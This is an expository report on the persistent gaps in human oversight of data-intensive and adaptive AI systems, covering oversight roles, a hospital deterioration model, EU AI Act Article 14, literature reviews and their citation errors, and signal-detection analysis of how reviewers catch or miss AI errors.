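# Persistent gaps in keeping humans in the loop of data-intensive, adaptive AI systems

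## What a human in the loop is asked to do

A human in the loop is a person who checks, corrects or approves what an AI system does as it operates. A radiologist who reads a head scan after software has marked suspicious regions is in the loop, and so is a programmer who approves each command that an AI coding agent proposes to run. Human oversight is the wider set of staff, tools and rules that an organisation uses to monitor an AI system and intervene to prevent harm. Hospitals and software companies rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, to guard against risks that remain despite technical safeguards. Oversight is difficult because many of these systems process more data than anyone can read, and many change after someone has approved them.

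Official definitions of human oversight differ mainly in how much they require of the person. *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, from the international standards body ISO, defines oversight as human control and monitoring. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), calls for at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

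*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's feedback helps to train the model. Someone who uses an AI agent today may be doing all three while also trying to finish a task.

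### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines listed human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches. The spatial metaphor is vague, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces it with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the system cannot produce a decision without her, she is in the loop and acts as a "gate", even if her compulsory sign-off has become routine. If the system goes ahead by default and she can stop or change the result, she is on the loop and acts as a "switch". On a well-known scale of automation, a computer that acts once a human approves is one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto, and that step turns the human from a gate into a switch.

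In the strict sense, a human is "in the loop" only if the process cannot continue without their approval. Everyday usage also includes a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. The distinction matters when something goes wrong and the person isn't paying attention, because a process that needs their approval stops, while one they can only override continues.

People on the loop also differ in when they can intervene. Someone watching a live dashboard can still stop a decision, while someone who reads the logs each day or audits them each week can only change what the system does next, by adjusting its settings or having it retrained. Baum and Laux count a person as a live overseer if she can act before a decision takes effect, even if the company holds a batch of decisions for some time until she has reviewed them. They also include people who set limits in advance. An automatic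 emergency stop happens too fast for a driver to intervene, but a person may be able to set how sensitive the braking is.

Each oversight role has its own weakness. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approving every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. People who watch for exceptions become less vigilant over time. Reviewing aggregate performance scales well, but reviewers notice harm to individuals late. Volume still pushes organisations towards later review, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people who periodically review an AI system's work, predicts that such delayed checking will become more common as systems grow more autonomous.

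A person can also hold one of these positions without being effective in it. When England's exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group was in place, but according to the EDPS, it had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

### Three layers of oversight

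Most real arrangements combine several positions. In the summer of 2025 researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work out a common framework, and Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, published the result. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation has to assign to named people and train them for. It consists of monitoring and intervening, and its measure of success is a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. The framework has at least three layers:

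- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they cause harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with behaviour across many cases, often over days or weeks. A system designer watches for a decline in the model's accuracy and eventually retrains it. The remedy may also be a change to the task, the staff or the organisation.
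- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require that the developers retrain the model.

The layers exist because some faults are invisible to most reviewers. A model that misses bleeding more often in one group of patients may look fine on any single scan, and the pattern appears only when someone compares its misses across groups. The designer who makes that comparison is too late to help the patient being scanned today. The layers therefore depend on people passing information between them, such as when a radiologist who keeps correcting the same mistake reports it to the developers. She is then both a user and an overseer of the tool, and has to fit both roles into the same shift.

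Gaube and colleagues tried their framework as a documentation template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template can help find gaps in an oversight plan, but these trials don't show that organisations that fill it in prevent more harm. Gaube and colleagues also list how to evaluate oversight as an open challenge.

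### A data-intensive system, from patient record to nurse

A data-intensive system uses so much data that its reviewers see mainly the result. One example is a hospital deterioration model, which estimates which patients are about to become much sicker. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how Stanford Hospital ran one.

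Every 15 minutes, the software takes 31 clinical measures from the patient's electronic health record and computes a score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher predicted risk that the patient will need the hospital's rapid response team, move to intensive care, suffer a cardiopulmonary arrest or die. A vendor supplied the model, and a local validation on 6,232 Stanford patients tested whether it could predict these events 6 to 18 hours ahead. When a patient's score reaches 65, an automated alert goes to the nurse and the physician, who hold a short structured meeting (a "huddle") and work through a checklist.

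At that rate each patient gets 96 scores a day, and a ward of 30 patients gets 2,880. Nobody reads them or could check the arithmetic behind them. The dataset used to build a model can be even larger. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes another deterioration model, built from 901,491 hospital admissions.

People can intervene at several points. The earliest is before the system goes live, when a committee can question the data, the model and above all the threshold. At Stanford, a validation study had found that a cutoff of 65 maximised precision and recall at 20%, meaning that about one in five patients above the cutoff went on to deteriorate, and about one in five of those who deteriorated had been above it. Whoever accepted that cutoff determined much of the nurse's later workload without her involvement.

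Staff can also correct a wrong entry in the record or supply a missing one. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that the vital signs and laboratory values behind early warning scores are often late or inconsistently documented, and that commonly used scores often detect fewer than 25% of events. Clinicians often notice subtle signs before the data reflect them, so a nurse at the bedside may know something that the score leaves out. This is perhaps the best reason for having her in the loop.

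When the model then issues an alert, the nurse and the physician assess the patient and decide what to do. Any treatment that follows depends on their decision, but they review only patients the model has flagged. A patient who scores 64 triggers no alert, huddle or checklist, so if the model is wrong about him, the workflow gives nobody a decision to review.

The last point of human involvement is downstream. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a literature review in a non-peer-reviewed preprint, describes hospitals that track the number of alerts and the share that are correct, and committees that can change a threshold or restrict, retrain or suspend a model. This is systemic oversight in the Dagstuhl sense, and it is the only one of these points at which anyone would find the missed patients as a group.

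### What the work demands of the reviewer

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. Supervising an AI agent imposes a heavy load because, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, the user has to keep in mind the agent's goal, plan, earlier actions and current state, and judge each new request for approval against all of these.

Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response caused by receiving many alerts, most of them of little use. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* gives the example of a sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) model that flags dozens of patients a day, alongside many laboratory notices and medication warnings. Users of AI agents report much the same problem with permission prompts, which they call approval fatigue.

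Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience. Fatigue leads clinicians to ignore alerts, while automation bias leads them to follow alerts too readily, so a remedy for one can easily make the other worse.

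These problems predate modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on industrial plants and flight decks to argue that automating the easy parts of a job can make the remaining parts harder. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching a machine takes over as something close to a beginner, when the process is probably misbehaving and calls for more skill than usual. She also cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Finally, she argued that if engineers install a computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no standard by which to judge its decisions, and so has been given an impossible task. The paper relies on industrial experience and earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Its last point applies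 mostly to checking in real time, since a reviewer who can wait for the outcome can compare the computer's decision with it.

### Four ways a model can behave after approval

Waiting for outcomes helps less if the system has changed in the meantime. A system is adaptive if an organisation retrains, updates or replaces its model after deployment. It helps to distinguish four cases, of which only the last three are adaptive.

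A locked model does not change after approval, but its accuracy can still decline once it is deployed if its inputs, or their relation to the outcome, change. Such a change in performance is called model drift. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, gives the example of a military image-analysis system that relies on older training data while it looks for targets in a new region. The committee found that the US Defense Department had no system for periodically checking for drift.

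A model retrained on a schedule changes in steps, called model updates, each of which can alter the model's output for the same input. If a hospital retrains its readmission model on newer records, for example, a patient with identical data might move from low risk to high, even though the model's name and screen stay the same. The schedule at least sets a date when somebody can compare the new version with the old one before clinicians use it.

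A model that learns continuously changes as new data arrive, so a committee has no finished version to approve. The committee can instead approve the learning procedure, set limits on how much performance may change, and keep measuring it.

In the fourth case, a vendor replaces a model behind an unchanged interface. For example, the supplier of a coding assistant upgrades the underlying model, and the assistant begins to choose different software libraries or handle unusual cases differently. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* warns that developers may notice only when new kinds of failure appear in their running product. The review offers this and the readmission model as illustrations and does not document a particular incident, but the logic is sound. Reviewers learn from experience where a system tends to go wrong, and an update they don't know about makes that experience unreliable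 while they remain just as confident in it.

Oversight becomes more complicated in a recursive AI system, where AI output is used to train, build or check an AI system, including the one that produced it. For example, an engineer might have one model write the code that trains its successor, have a second model review that code, and read only the second model's summary. Mitchell and colleagues point to a possible feedback loop: developers commonly train models on human feedback, so if the people giving it have stopped looking closely, the training reinforces the poor oversight.

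### Which evidence bears on which problem

Laws, guidance and literature reviews show what organisations are supposed to do and which problems specialists recognise, but not how often reviewers miss errors. Measuring that requires observing people and models, and the right kind of observation depends on the problem.

| Problem | Evidence that bears on it most directly | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
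| Too many alerts | Detection theory; hospital records of alerts and responses | Records seldom reveal whether ignoring an alert was the right choice |
| Accepting wrong AI output | Controlled experiments, in which the researchers know the right answer | Participants know that they are in a study, and errors are often more frequent than in practice |
| Loss of skill | Records of the same professionals before and after they adopt AI | Other things change over the same months |
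| Hasty approval of code and agent actions | Logs and code-review records from software teams | A quick approval may be careless or well founded |
| Models that change after approval | Studies that follow a model's performance over years | Results depend on the site and the model |
| AI that trains, builds or checks AI | Simulations and laboratory tests | Set-ups are simpler than commercial development |
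| Too little staff, authority or measurement | Surveys and incident reports | Organisations describe themselves, and many failures never reach a report |

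## What laws, guidance and literature reviews list as unsolved

Under the EU's AI Act, a company may put a high-risk AI system on the European market only if people can oversee it effectively. The Act calls the company that develops the system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A hospital is usually a deployer, and many of its diagnostic tools, triage algorithms and decision aids are likely to count as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, lists what a reviewer must be able to do but sets no standard for how well she must do it.

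### Article 14, clause by clause

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, examined the article while it was still a proposal. He quotes the European Commission's 2021 draft, which lists five abilities that the adopted Act keeps in substance.

The first requirement on the list is that reviewers "understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, and Article 13 obliges providers to give them the information to do so. For the Stanford nurse, that would include how often the alerts are wrong. Laux points out that the Act doesn't specify which qualifications she needs. The clause also doesn't require her to relearn the system after an update.

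Reviewers must also remain aware of automation bias, an unusual requirement because it concerns a state of mind. A hospital can show that its radiologists attended a course on the subject, but attendance is poor evidence that they will reject a wrong suggestion at the end of a long shift.

The third ability is to "correctly interpret" the output, and how much a person can interpret depends on how much time she has. According to *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop*, clinicians in an emergency department need explanations they can take in within seconds, while a tumour board (a meeting of specialists who plan cancer treatment) can discuss the AI's suggestions at length. The clause does not distinguish between these situations. Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that explainable systems do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

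The next item is the power to decide against using the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. People who have this power may not use it. Junior clinicians, for instance, may hesitate to overrule a tool that senior leaders have endorsed. The power also doesn't help with patients the model never flags.

Overriding an AI system more often is not always safer. Laux notes that some aircraft makers let the automated flight system overrule the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot overrule the system. The European Parliament proposed an exception to Article 14 under which people should not interfere if doing so would increase the risk or worsen performance. Reviewers would have trouble applying such a rule because they would need to know beforehand that the machine was right.

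The last clause covers interrupting the system altogether. Switching off a deterioration model stops its correct warnings as well as its false alarms, and the clause leaves each organisation to decide who may switch it off and on what evidence.

None of the five clauses sets a quantity. Article 14 doesn't limit how many alerts a nurse may receive in a shift, set a minimum time per case, or specify what share of errors reviewers must catch. It also doesn't require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors. A hospital could therefore meet every clause on paper while its reviewers missed most of the model's mistakes. Laux accepts that a law covering every sector may be unable to specify much more while there are no standards for effective oversight. This is a fair reason to leave out numbers, since a sensible alert limit for an intensive care unit would be meaningless in hiring, but a weaker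 reason to leave out testing, because a law can require organisations to test their reviewers without setting a required score.

The draft also left unclear whether reviewers may use other AI tools to do the checking. Laux thinks they may have to, because people find it hard to audit complex systems. Under the Act, the provider is supposed to build in the means of oversight and the deployer is supposed to use them, but that division becomes less clear when an adaptive system learns from its users' feedback or someone retrains it on new data. Laux would assign duties to developers case by case, wherever there would otherwise be a gap.

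Article 14 still goes further than the EU's earlier rule in the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to *solely* automated decisions. Critics warned that a company could escape that rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends, and data protection authorities responded that oversight must be more than a "token gesture". Article 14 applies to high-risk systems regardless of how much a human takes part, so it also covers those that only make recommendations.

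### Deployers' duties and the new dates

Article 26 sets out deployers' duties. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for hospitals, quotes the article's requirement that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". "Support" could include staff and time, but the provision doesn't define it. Hospitals must also monitor the system and keep its logs, which would give them some data to check how their reviewers perform. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

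The guide derives a ten-step plan from the text of the Act and applies it to an imaginary breast cancer system. It is useful as a reading of the law, but it contains no evidence that a hospital following the plan would catch more errors.

In a June 2026 publication, Dennstädt and colleagues told hospitals to be ready by August. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, then entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). As of October 2026, regulators therefore cannot yet enforce Article 14, and no cases show how they would judge whether oversight is "effective".

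Technical standards may supply some of the missing detail. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that "specify measures and procedures for human oversight". By that August, ISO's committee on AI had published 20 standards, and Laux found nothing in them on how to make oversight effective. One called for "a qualified human in the loop" to authorise automated decisions. ISO's separate guidance defines human oversight, but the definition alone isn't enough for an organisation to recognise oversight that fails.

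### What health bodies ask of hospitals

Health care guidance pays more attention to working conditions. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* summarises reports in which the World Health Organization (WHO) says that AI should support professional judgement, and that clinicians and patients should know when a tool is in use and what its limitations are. The WHO also warns that oversight will not be meaningful if a hospital adds AI to an overburdened clinic without adjusting workloads or infrastructure. Article 14 leaves this problem out, but the WHO only warns about it and gives no number.

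In the United States, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) focuses on how hospitals organise oversight. According to the same review, it asks them to set up AI oversight committees, assess their own readiness, monitor tools in use and give staff a way to report AI incidents. Such a committee could find that a ward ignores most of its alerts, but the review mentions no level of ignored alerts at which the committee would have to act.

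### Green's objection and Laux's reply

These rules assume that a person with enough training and authority can do the job. Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveyed oversight policies and concluded from empirical research that people are mostly unable to perform the functions the policies assign to them. According to Laux's summary of the evidence, people rely too much on algorithmic advice in some settings and too little in others, and they are bad at judging how accurate a prediction is.

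If Green is right, an oversight mandate can be harmful as well as inadequate. Laux cites research finding that people initially trust an AI system more when told that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human catches no errors. Gaube and colleagues add that organisations may make scapegoats of individual overseers when a system fails.

Laux accepts much of the critique, although he notes that researchers still debate the evidence on these biases. Like Green, he looks to institutions for the remedy. He models his approach on democratic government, which builds in checks because officeholders may be incompetent or self-interested, and people can trust it because of those checks. He treats reviewers with the same suspicion and calls the approach institutionalised distrust. Its six principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of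 institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency.

In a hospital, periodical mandates might mean that approval of a model lapses after a year unless a committee renews it. This would suit adaptive systems well, because people would have to re-examine a model that may have changed. Collective decisions might mean that two clinicians settle a contested case, and justiciability might mean that a patient can challenge the outcome before an independent body.

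Green's objection, however, is about how people perform, while the six principles come from political theory. Laux offers them as a framework, mainly for public institutions, and does not claim that they remove the risk. A committee whose members all rely too heavily on the same tool may repeat the mistake an individual would make. Whether the principles help depends largely on whether reviewers fail because of how people think or because of how organisations arrange their work. Experiments can partly separate these causes by changing the arrangement and seeing whether similar people then catch more errors.

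### Four reviews and the gaps they name

Four overviews of the field appeared between February and August 2026, and they differ a good deal in method.

*From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* is a narrative review of laws, guidelines and studies on healthcare and AI development. It prioritises authoritative documents over exhaustive coverage, ranking regulators' documents first, expert consensus second and academic work third. It does not formally score the quality of its sources.

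In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) systematically reviewed 134 studies. They searched Scopus and Google Scholar for work published between January 2018 and January 2026, then screened abstracts followed by full texts. These steps make their selection easier to check, but their protocol has no step for scoring the quality of each study. They also present Executive Order 14110 as part of US policy, although President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

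The Dagstuhl framework's open challenges come from discussions among specialists, who chose the supporting literature without a systematic search. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) sort the risks of working with AI into six clusters, including cognitive burden, misjudged trust and loss of skill. They state no search method. They say that the causal links they draw between clusters remain largely untested, and that most of their literature comes from Western, well-resourced institutions.

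| Gap | *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* | Lazaros and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load and alert fatigue | Named; little formal treatment so far | Named; fatigue and lapses of attention | Limits of attention named; alert fatigue not singled out | Named; one of the six clusters |
| Adaptive and foundation models | Named; unclear who re-checks an updated model | In part; calls for long-run checks for drift | In part; warning signs that shift over time | Not a separate gap |
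| Recursive systems | Mentioned for AI development, but absent from the final list of gaps | In part; systems that decide when to call a human | In part; systems of several interacting models or agents | In part; errors that pass between agents |
| Uneven capacity | Named | In part; small firms and low-resource health care | Calls for training and support, without comparing organisations | Noted as a limit of the literature |
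| Measures of oversight | Named as underdeveloped | Proposes five areas to evaluate | Named; legal compliance is hard to test | Calls for long-term studies |

The gap they agree on most is cognitive load, and Ahmed and colleagues explain why it is hard to close. Detailed explanations should help clinicians judge an AI's advice, but they also take effort to read, and an overloaded clinician may simply accept the advice. Designs that force people to think before they accept a recommendation also add work and frustration. Organisations can misjudge the load from the start. Lazaros and colleagues describe a case study of AI in government in which early deployments required more work from people than expected.

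Lazaros and colleagues point out a flaw in having an AI system refer cases to a human only when the risk is high or its confidence is low. If the system misjudges its own reliability, it will refer fewer cases just when it needs more supervision. They recommend fixed rules that send high-risk cases to a person regardless of the system's confidence, random compulsory audits, and a separate model to monitor for problems.

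*From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* asks who should confirm that an adaptive hospital model is still safe and fair after retraining, and how they can do so without repeating the full pre-launch evaluation. US regulators partly address this with rules for changes that a manufacturer plans in advance.

The reviews cover recursive systems least. Most of the relevant material is about chains of AI agents, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input and an error becomes harder to trace as it passes from agent to agent. These chains overlap with recursive systems, but their agents need not train or check one another. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible, and that developers may have to set guardrails before deployment.

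Gaube and colleagues observe that the legal criteria for oversight are hard to turn into tests. Lazaros and colleagues cite a study of Article 14 in public administration that questioned whether mandatory human involvement improves outcomes or merely shifts liability. Nobody can settle that question for a given hospital or agency without measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Checking the citations

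The narrative review covers healthcare and AI development, the same two fields as the main evidence on this subject, but its sourcing is poor. Its text cites works numbered up to 137, but the reference list posted with it ends at 98. The sentence in the abstract that describes the persistent gaps cites eleven works, seven of which are missing from that list.

Other numbers lead to the wrong work:

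- For alert fatigue, the review repeatedly cites numbers 61 to 63. These are publications on putting machine learning into production. A study of alert fatigue by Ancker and colleagues (2017) is in the list, but as number 42.
- For guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, it cites numbers 43 and 44. One is about broadband access as a factor in health, and the other about why physicians don't adopt decision support. The agency's documents on AI software are at 36 and 37.
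- The references for the AI Act (7) and for two WHO reports (10 and 11) are correct, and numbers 90 to 92 do lead to studies of AI-assisted coding.

The pattern suggests that someone shortened the reference list without renumbering the citations in the text, possibly while preparing the preprint for posting. The gaps may still be real, but readers can't use the review's citations to check how strong the evidence on alert fatigue is.

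The overview by Ahmed and colleagues has a milder version of the same problem. Its passages on alert fatigue rely mainly on a handbook chapter on AI in healthcare and a preprint about when an AI system should withhold help. The two overviews that discuss alert fatigue most directly therefore offer little evidence about it.

Agreement between the four is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Laux is one of the Dagstuhl framework's 20 authors, and the framework cites both his article and Green's. Gaube and colleagues share several sources with Ahmed and colleagues, including the same review of automation bias and the same report on risks from multiple agents, so agreement between these two overviews partly reflects their shared sources.

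The number of reviews that name a problem doesn't measure its size, because a review includes only what its authors have noticed. A frequently named gap may also have been studied already. Ancker and colleagues examined how workload and repeated alerts affect alert fatigue nine years before the narrative review listed the subject among its persistent gaps. The review found that governance frameworks lacked formal treatment of alert fatigue, not that research on it was missing. Reviews may also give only a line or two to a newer practice, such as using one AI system to check another, even if many software teams already depend on it, because they look back over published work.

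## What detection theory predicts about reviewers, and how oversight can be measured

Part of the alert problem is arithmetic and would exist even if reviewers never got tired. A model that looks for a rare event among many patients raises mostly false alarms unless it is extremely accurate. Similar arithmetic applies to the people who check AI output, and it helps show what to measure to find out whether they catch errors.

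### How a fairly accurate model raises mostly false alarms

Three numbers determine what share of alerts are correct. The model's sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients it flags. Its specificity is the share of stable patients it does not flag. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all patients who will deteriorate.

Out of all patients, the model correctly flags a share equal to sensitivity × *p* and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore:

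PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

In a hypothetical hospital with 400 inpatients, 2%, or 8 people, will deteriorate today. A model with 80% sensitivity flags 6.4 of them on average. At 90% specificity, it also wrongly flags 10% of the 392 stable patients, or 39.2 on average. Staff receive about 46 alerts, and only 14% are correct.

If specificity falls to 85%, perhaps because the model has drifted, false alarms rise to 58.8. Staff then receive about 65 alerts a day, under 10% of them correct. At five minutes per alert, review time grows from 3.8 to 5.4 hours, and staff find no additional patients. A drop of five percentage points adds this many false alarms because specificity applies to 392 people, while sensitivity applies to only 8.

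For the same reason, better sensitivity would barely raise the PPV. If the model caught all 8 patients, only 17% of its alerts would be correct. Specificity would have to reach about 98.4% for half of the alerts to be correct at the original sensitivity. PPV also depends on the base rate. The original model would have a PPV of 47% in a unit where 10% of patients deteriorate, so a PPV measured in one hospital or ward may not hold in another.

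A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but it then misses more patients. If Stanford's cutoff had the same 20% precision and 20% recall in the imaginary hospital, staff would get 8 alerts a day and spend 40 minutes on them, but the model would miss more than 6 of the 8 patients. To choose between the two settings, the hospital has to decide how many hours of staff time detecting one more patient is worth.

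The example simplifies by assuming one alert per patient per day, but a system that recalculates its score every 15 minutes has many chances to raise a false alarm about the same patient. It also assumes that every alert takes the same time to review, although a nurse can dismiss some at a glance.

Cybersecurity has a similar problem. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites figures from Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software, that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and report that 83% are false. Vectra has an interest in making the problem look large, but the resulting PPV of 17% is close to the one in the hospital example.

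### The reviewer as a second detector

A person who checks AI output is also looking for a rare event, a wrong output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that this work be analysed with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. The wrong output is the signal, and the reviewer either rejects or accepts each output.

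Her hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects. Her false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of correct outputs that she rejects. The theory assumes that each output gives her some evidence that it is wrong, and that she rejects it if the evidence exceeds a cutoff. The evidence varies from case to case and follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve, which is centered on a higher value for wrong outputs than for correct ones, though the two curves usually overlap. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory*, the normal curve came from Gauss's work on errors in physical measurement and later let researchers express differences between signals in standard units.

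Two formulas turn *H* and *F* into a description of the reviewer:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The distance between the two curves is d′, which is 0 for a reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The criterion c is the position of her cutoff, and it is positive if she is reluctant to reject and negative if she rejects readily. Both d′ and the model's detection rate are called "sensitivity", but the reviewer's equivalent of that rate is *H*.

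Suppose an AI system produces 500 outputs, 10 of them wrong. A skilled reviewer with *H* = 0.7 and *F* = 0.1 rejects 7 wrong outputs and 49 correct ones, 56 in total. A reviewer who rejects 56 outputs at random, without reading them, catches about one error. The table also includes a reluctant reviewer, who is as able as the skilled one but needs more evidence before rejecting an output, and a reviewer who approves everything.

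| Reviewer | *H* | *F* | Outputs rejected | Errors caught | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.70 | 0.10 | 56 | 7 | 89.6% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Random | 0.11 | 0.11 | 56 | about 1 | 87.2% | 0 | 1.22 |
| Reluctant | 0.46 | 0.03 | about 19 | 4 or 5 | 96.1% | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.0% | not defined | not defined |

The override rate, which is the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects, cannot measure oversight. It is 11.2% for both the skilled and the random reviewer, although the skilled reviewer catches about six times as many errors. A hospital that sees its override rate fall can't tell from that number whether the model has improved or the staff have stopped reading its outputs.

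The share of correct decisions is even more misleading. The reviewer who approves everything scores highest, simply because 98% of the outputs are right.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out a related weakness in studies of AI assistance, which often measure accuracy and agreement with the AI. These measures can hide a change in how much evidence users demand. The paper compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that help users test hypotheses, and reports that users of the second kind demand about as much evidence as they do without AI.

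An organisation needs to know which of the two quantities is low, because the remedies differ. The reluctant reviewer needs a reason to act on the doubts she already has, not training in spotting errors. A longer account of how the AI reached its answer could affect her in either of two ways, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes for language models that check recommendations. A convincing account might make errors harder to recognise, which lowers d′, or the extra steps might invite suspicion, which lowers c. Overall accuracy could change in either case, so it wouldn't show which had happened.

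Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. It requires that the relevant information be available to the reviewer, and that she notice it and interpret it correctly. A failure in any of these would lower d′. They mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as a separate obstacle, and these would probably raise c. In two online experiments on people who validated information extracted by AI, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* found that two aspects of design, the information participants received beforehand and its presentation during the task, each significantly affected how well they detected errors.

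The theory also applies to unfair outputs, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Rejecting a job application may be unfair by one definition and fair by another, so a reviewer's hit rate would depend on the definition.

### How ready a reviewer should be to reject

The best criterion depends on how common errors are, how well the reviewer can recognise them and what each kind of mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out. In the standard form of the theory, she should reject an output when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where:

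β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of a wrongful rejection / cost of a missed error)

In this formula *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong. The corresponding criterion is c = ln(β) / d′.

If 2% of outputs are wrong and a missed error costs the same as a wrongful rejection, β is 49. A reviewer with the skilled reviewer's d′ would then do best by rejecting almost nothing, and would catch only about one error in ten. If a missed error costs 49 times as much as a wrongful rejection, β falls to 1, and she would do best by rejecting more outputs, including about 82% of the errors and 18% of the correct outputs.

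Reviewers may therefore have understandable reasons to let errors through. A wrongful rejection takes up their time immediately, while a missed error mostly harms the patient or customer, and reviewers may never hear about it. An organisation that wants them to weigh these mistakes differently has to give them time to reject more outputs.

### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiments, reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), observers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

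That paper also lists studies that found the effect with letters, driving hazards, luggage X-rays, mammograms and skin lesions. Experience doesn't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

The rarity of a particular kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers of an AI system may likewise see mistakes often enough to stay alert, but hardly ever see one dangerous type.

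Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Some misses are slips, in which a person who has answered "absent" hundreds of times does so again out of habit. In some experiments, observers caught these mistakes when they could correct their last answer. With harder images, such as luggage X-rays, the effect of rarity mostly persisted despite that option. Observers may also stop searching sooner when targets are rare, or demand more evidence before they report one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributes the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

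Several obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which researchers forced observers to wait before answering, or used an eye tracker to show them which areas they hadn't looked at. Neither removed the prevalence effect. Filming observers improved their detection overall but did not help specifically with rare targets, and results were mixed when two people searched. Rewards help somewhat, although *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that prevalence had the stronger influence when the two conflicted.

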